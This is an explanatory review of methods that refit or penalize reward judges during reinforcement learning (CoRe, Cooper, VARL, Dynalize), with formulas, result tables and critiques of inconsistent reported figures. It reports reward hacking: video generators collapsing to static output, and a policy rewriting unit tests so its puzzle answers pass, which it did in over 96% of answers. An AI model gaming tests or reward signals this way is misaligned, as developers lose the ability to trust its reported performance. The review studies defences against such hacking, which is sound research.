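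With a frozen judge and no other restraint, the reward leveled off near 0.95 within about 20 updates, and by step 100 the videos had collapsed. Su and colleagues slowed this failure by adding a data loss, the same loss on real videos used to train the generator originally. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while the motion score, the percentage of test videos that a benchmark classifies as moving, fell from 68.06 to 27.78.

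They next refitted the judge throughout training on new samples from the generator, and trained the generator toward a fixed, high score. In two runs with different learning rates, the motion score rose to 83.72 and 89.67, then fell to 16.67 and 19.44. The videos had become almost static, which raised their scores for consistency between frames. Out-of-date training data probably doesn't explain the drop, because the judge had been learning from the generator's latest samples.

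The full method, CoRe, had a motion score of 86.72 at step 600. It also refits the judge, but it changes what both networks learn from. Each prompt in the training data comes with a good real video and a poor one, which might have little or unstable motion. Let x̂ be a generated video, x⁺ the good real video, x⁻ the poor one and ℓ the judge's score. The judge minimizes the average of

log(1 + e^(ℓ(x̂) − ℓ(x⁺))) + ½ log(1 + e^(ℓ(x⁻) − ℓ(x⁺)))

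Both terms are Bradley-Terry losses with the good real video as the winner. The loser is a generated video in the first term and a poor real video in the second.

The formula that Ma and colleagues proved for distillation also gives the best possible score here. It compares good videos with the weighted mixture of everything that loses to them:

ℓ(x) = log( p_good(x) / (p_gen(x) + ½ p_poor(x)) ) + c

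Suppose that 80% of the good videos for a prompt show movement, compared with 20% of the poor ones. Once 80% of the generated videos also show movement, an ordinary discriminator scores moving and static videos equally. A judge that also trains on the poor videos still scores moving videos 0.98 points higher than static ones. Adding the poor videos as an extra class therefore keeps some information about quality in the score, even when generated videos match the good ones.

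In this example the lead never disappears. Even if the generator made only moving videos, they would score 0.37 points higher than static ones, so a generator that simply maximized the score would overshoot the good videos' 80%. CoRe gives the generator a relative target instead, with the loss

max(0, ℓ(x⁺) − ℓ(x̂))

This loss is zero once the generated video scores as high as the good real video for the same prompt, which happened on 44% of steps. Under the fixed target, the generator had to reach a score of 0.9, but the judge gave both real and generated videos only about 0.55, so the reward loss kept pushing the generator at every step.

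CoRe also includes a kernel anchor, which compares the two videos' features, z, inside the judge:

1 − exp(−‖z(x̂) − z(x⁺)‖² / (2σ²))

Here σ sets how quickly the penalty grows. The penalty is zero when the features match and approaches 1 as they move apart, so a high score alone doesn't remove it. Finally, the data loss keeps the generator close to real videos. It also stabilizes the judge, whose input features change whenever the generator does.

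Su and colleagues compared the generator objectives in runs that shared a starting point and kept refitting the judge:

| Generator's objective | Motion | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| Fixed target, step 500 | 56.9 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| Relative target, step 500 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 95.9 |
| Relative target and kernel anchor, step 600 | 81.9 to 84.7 | 61.2 to 61.5 | 91.2 to 91.4 |

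The relative target stopped the loss of motion, but most of the gain came from the kernel anchor, which Su and colleagues say leads the generator to copy the camera and object movement of the matching real video. CoRe's improvement in motion therefore comes more from imitating real videos than from the judge's score. Su and colleagues report that these runs differed only in the generator's objective, so the judge was presumably trained on the poor videos in all of them. If so, the poor videos did not prevent the decline under the fixed target, and the comparison doesn't show how much they help.

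Some of the paper's numbers conflict. One table gives the frozen run a motion score of 54.17 at step 500, while two others give 67.06 and 68.1, so it isn't clear how early the decline began. CoRe's reported motion score of 86.72 is missing from the full list of runs, which gives 81.9 and 84.7 for its two settings. The lower figures are more plausible, because the score seems to be a percentage of 72 videos and 86.72% of 72 isn't a whole number. The listed CoRe runs average 81.0 and 81.4 over six measures of quality, no better than the original model's 81.4, although the main comparison reports 84.05 for CoRe.

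The runs were also short. With the fixed target and the lower learning rate, the motion score was still 77.78 at step 400 but had collapsed by step 750, so CoRe's result at step 600 doesn't rule out a later decline. Nobody has yet tested the method on a larger model.

### Realness and quality

A judge trained only to tell real samples from generated ones can rely on any difference between them, including a faint pattern in the pixels that no viewer would notice. A generator trained on the judge's score learns to produce samples that pass as real, but those samples may not be any better.

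*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to repair faulty programs. In one version, the only reward was a discriminator's estimate of how likely it was that a person had written the repair. If the human repairs all work, an ideal discriminator would give almost no reward to a repair that fails. The model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its repairs became no more accurate. The size of an edit is easy to see in the text, but checking whether a repair is correct requires working out what the program does.

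They found a similar shortcut with short stories. A discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Training was steadier when another language model first summarized each story's plot, characters and style, and the discriminator saw only the summary.

A developer can teach a two-class judge something about quality by choosing the real examples carefully. In *Fake it till You Make it*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called GAN-RM to distinguish 500 selected images from an image generator's output. They used it to pick the best and worst of ten images for each prompt, trained the generator on those pairs, and could then refit the judge for another round. Images that GAN-RM ranked higher also tended to score higher with three existing models of human preference. When the real examples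 were safe images, the same method produced a judge of safety.

GAN-RM has no labels that rank one output above another, so its only information about quality comes from the choice of target images. If those images also share a color palette, the judge can learn to reward the palette. GAN-RM also adds the generated images it scores highest to its training data as partly positive examples, which could reinforce this mistake.

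### Labels from a rule

On mathematics problems, a program can often supply the missing labels. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Math-Verify, which extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference answer. On a benchmark of checked solutions, 96% of the solutions Math-Verify accepted were correct (345 of 360). But it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions (345 of 549), because it often couldn't read answers in an unusual format.

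Cooper therefore uses Math-Verify to train a more flexible judge, which takes the problem, the reference answer and the solution as input. At every step, the policy trains on the judge's scores. The method then picks a solution that Math-Verify accepts, and an assistant language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify rejects the rewrite, the original and the rewrite become a new comparison for training the judge, with no human labeling needed.

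Hong and colleagues compared this method with the same judge left frozen and with Math-Verify as the only reward. These are average accuracies over five mathematics tests:

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen judge | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

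The table gives an average of 38.9% for the frozen judge's Qwen run, but the five scores listed average 29.2%, so the judge's failure may have been worse than the reported average suggests. The training reward in that run rose sharply to nearly 1.0 as accuracy collapsed, whereas with Cooper it stayed around 0.5.

Updating the judge clearly helped, but it beat using the rule directly by only about half a point. The comparison also doesn't show why the updates worked. The rewritten solutions teach the judge to pay attention to the final answer. Because they come from the assistant model, the policy's own exploits are never used as the losing examples. A frozen judge trained on many such pairs in advance might also have resisted exploitation.

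### Demonstrations behind a verifier

Damani and colleagues' main method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), keeps a fixed verifier and adds a discriminator that trains with the policy. The reward is

V × D

where V is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's estimate that the output is a demonstration. Looking human earns nothing unless the output also passes. A sum of the two would let a policy collect the verifier's point for an output that the discriminator had recognized as a cheat.

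The clearest test used arithmetic puzzles and a flawed verifier. The policy had to return its solution in one file and the unchanged test in another, but it could pass by rewriting the test. The demonstrations came from another language model, o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated in this way. When the verifier was the only reward, the rate of cheating ended above 96%, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, it ended at 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly around step 30 of the VARL run. Damani and colleagues suggest that it fell because the discriminator learned to recognize it as the policy's work once it became common.

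VARL also helped where the verifier was sound but incomplete. It raised the accuracy of program repairs from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human ones. A policy trained on the verifier alone tended to rewrite the whole program. For stories, where a language model served as the verifier, VARL raised the win rate against human-written stories from 2% to 22%. Training on that verifier alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones.

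The static judge in all these comparisons is the verifier. Another run could train a discriminator once and then freeze it, which would show how much of the benefit comes from retraining and how much from the demonstrations.

### Penalties over an unchanged reward model

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, kept the reward model frozen and changed the reward around it. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses every five steps. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favor and can add one written penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every response against the active penalties, and each one that applies subtracts half a point:

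reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

They trained a policy with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks, counseling and creative writing. Separate benchmarks measured quality, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counseling and 0 to 100 for writing. "End" is the average over the last 50 steps:

| Training | Counseling, best | Counseling, end | Writing, best | Writing, end |
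|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, about 60% of counseling replies ended up starting with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmarks, which could have favored Dynalize. But when two other models graded the counseling conversations, the gains were at least as large.

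Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons based on the exploits they had found to the original 30,000, then trained a new policy against the retrained reward model. The new policy's quality again rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, and most of its exploits were new.

In this test, the reward model was refit only once and then stayed frozen for the whole run. The new labels also depended partly on the old reward model, because each preferred response had to be in the top quarter of that model's scores. The result is evidence against a single refit, but weaker evidence about refitting throughout training.

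Dynalize reacts only to habits that have already appeared, and it must run another model on every response. Its advantage over changing a reward model's weights is that developers can read each penalty and remove a bad one.

### How a moving judge can go wrong

In VARL's puzzle task, a discriminator that forgets an old exploit could start rewarding it again. Suppose the discriminator has learned to reject cheating, and only 1% of the answers that pass now cheat. Since 10% of the demonstrations cheat, an ideal discriminator refitted only on the newest answers would score a cheating answer at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 0.91, and an honest one at 0.48. The reward would again favor cheating, and the policy and discriminator could keep repeating this cycle.

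Damani and colleagues guard against this with two replay buffers, which store earlier outputs that passed the verifier. One holds the most recent outputs and the other a random sample from the whole run, and each supplies half of the discriminator's generated examples. If 30% of the answers in the second buffer cheat, cheating makes up 15.5% of the combined examples. The ideal discriminator then gives a cheating answer 0.39 and an honest one 0.52, so the model still earns less reward for cheating. The buffers may partly explain why the final cheating rate was lower than in the demonstrations, although the paper's comparisons don't isolate their effect.

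The distillation pool that Ma and colleagues used held only recent comparisons, so it could not retain an exploit from much earlier. Dynalize has no permanent memory either. It drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it, and if the penalized behavior returns, the large model has to detect it again. In the creative-writing run, Dynalize added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and again at step 45.

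A judge that changes during training can also drift along with the policy. In CoRe, the generator's updates change the features that the judge reads, even between refits. Drift also makes the reward harder to interpret. With a frozen judge, a rising reward alongside falling quality is a recognizable warning. But Cooper's reward stayed near 0.5 while accuracy improved, and the gap between real and generated scores in CoRe stayed near zero, so a developer can't tell from either number whether the outputs are getting better.

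Checking the judge on a fixed test set doesn't solve this problem. Hong and colleagues report that the Cooper judge's accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout training. But the frozen judge's accuracy was fixed at 89.4%, and the policy trained with it still collapsed.

Refitting a judge on automatic labels can spread the errors in those labels. Only about 4% of the solutions that Math-Verify accepted were wrong, but if a policy finds a kind of wrong answer that Math-Verify accepts, each update could train the judge to reward it. Rejections are less reliable, since 204 of the 738 solutions that Math-Verify rejected (28%) were correct. Cooper uses a rejection to confirm that a solution rewritten by an assistant model is wrong, so if the assistant changes only the format of the answer, a correct solution could become a losing example. The error rate for Cooper's rejections is probably well below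 28%, because the assistant is instructed to make the answer wrong.

### GAN remedies in the new systems

These systems reuse several GAN techniques and alter others:

| GAN technique | What the newer systems do |
|---|---|
| Storing older samples | VARL keeps samples from the whole run |
| Scoring generated samples relative to real ones | CoRe does this for the judge and also uses it to tell the generator when to stop |
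| Letting the discriminator compare a batch of samples | Dynalize's large model reads 32 responses together, so it can notice habits that look harmless in one response |
| Holding back a discriminator that is too accurate | VARL skips updates when accuracy reaches 80% |
| Training on real and generated samples only | CoRe adds poor real videos, and Cooper compares right answers with wrong ones |
| Matching the data | VARL rewards resemblance only in outputs that pass the verifier |
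| Using the logarithm of D as the reward | VARL uses D itself |

VARL can't use the logarithm of D because it multiplies the two signals. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so an output that passed the verifier would earn less than one that failed and got zero. Using D itself avoids this, but the reward again becomes flat when the discriminator is confident. The 80% limit on the discriminator's accuracy reduces that risk. Such limits are a common precaution in GAN training, and this one is more useful because VARL can't also rely on the logarithm to prevent flat rewards.

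Storing older samples needs more care with a preference reward model than with a discriminator. An old discriminator example keeps its correct label because the policy did generate it. An old preference label also stays correct if people's standards haven't changed, but if both responses in the pair share an exploit, the label doesn't show whether the exploit is bad. A useful store for a reward model would therefore pair old exploits with ordinary good responses, as Baldo and colleagues did for their retrained reward model. The labels would also need to come from a source other than the judge being retrained.
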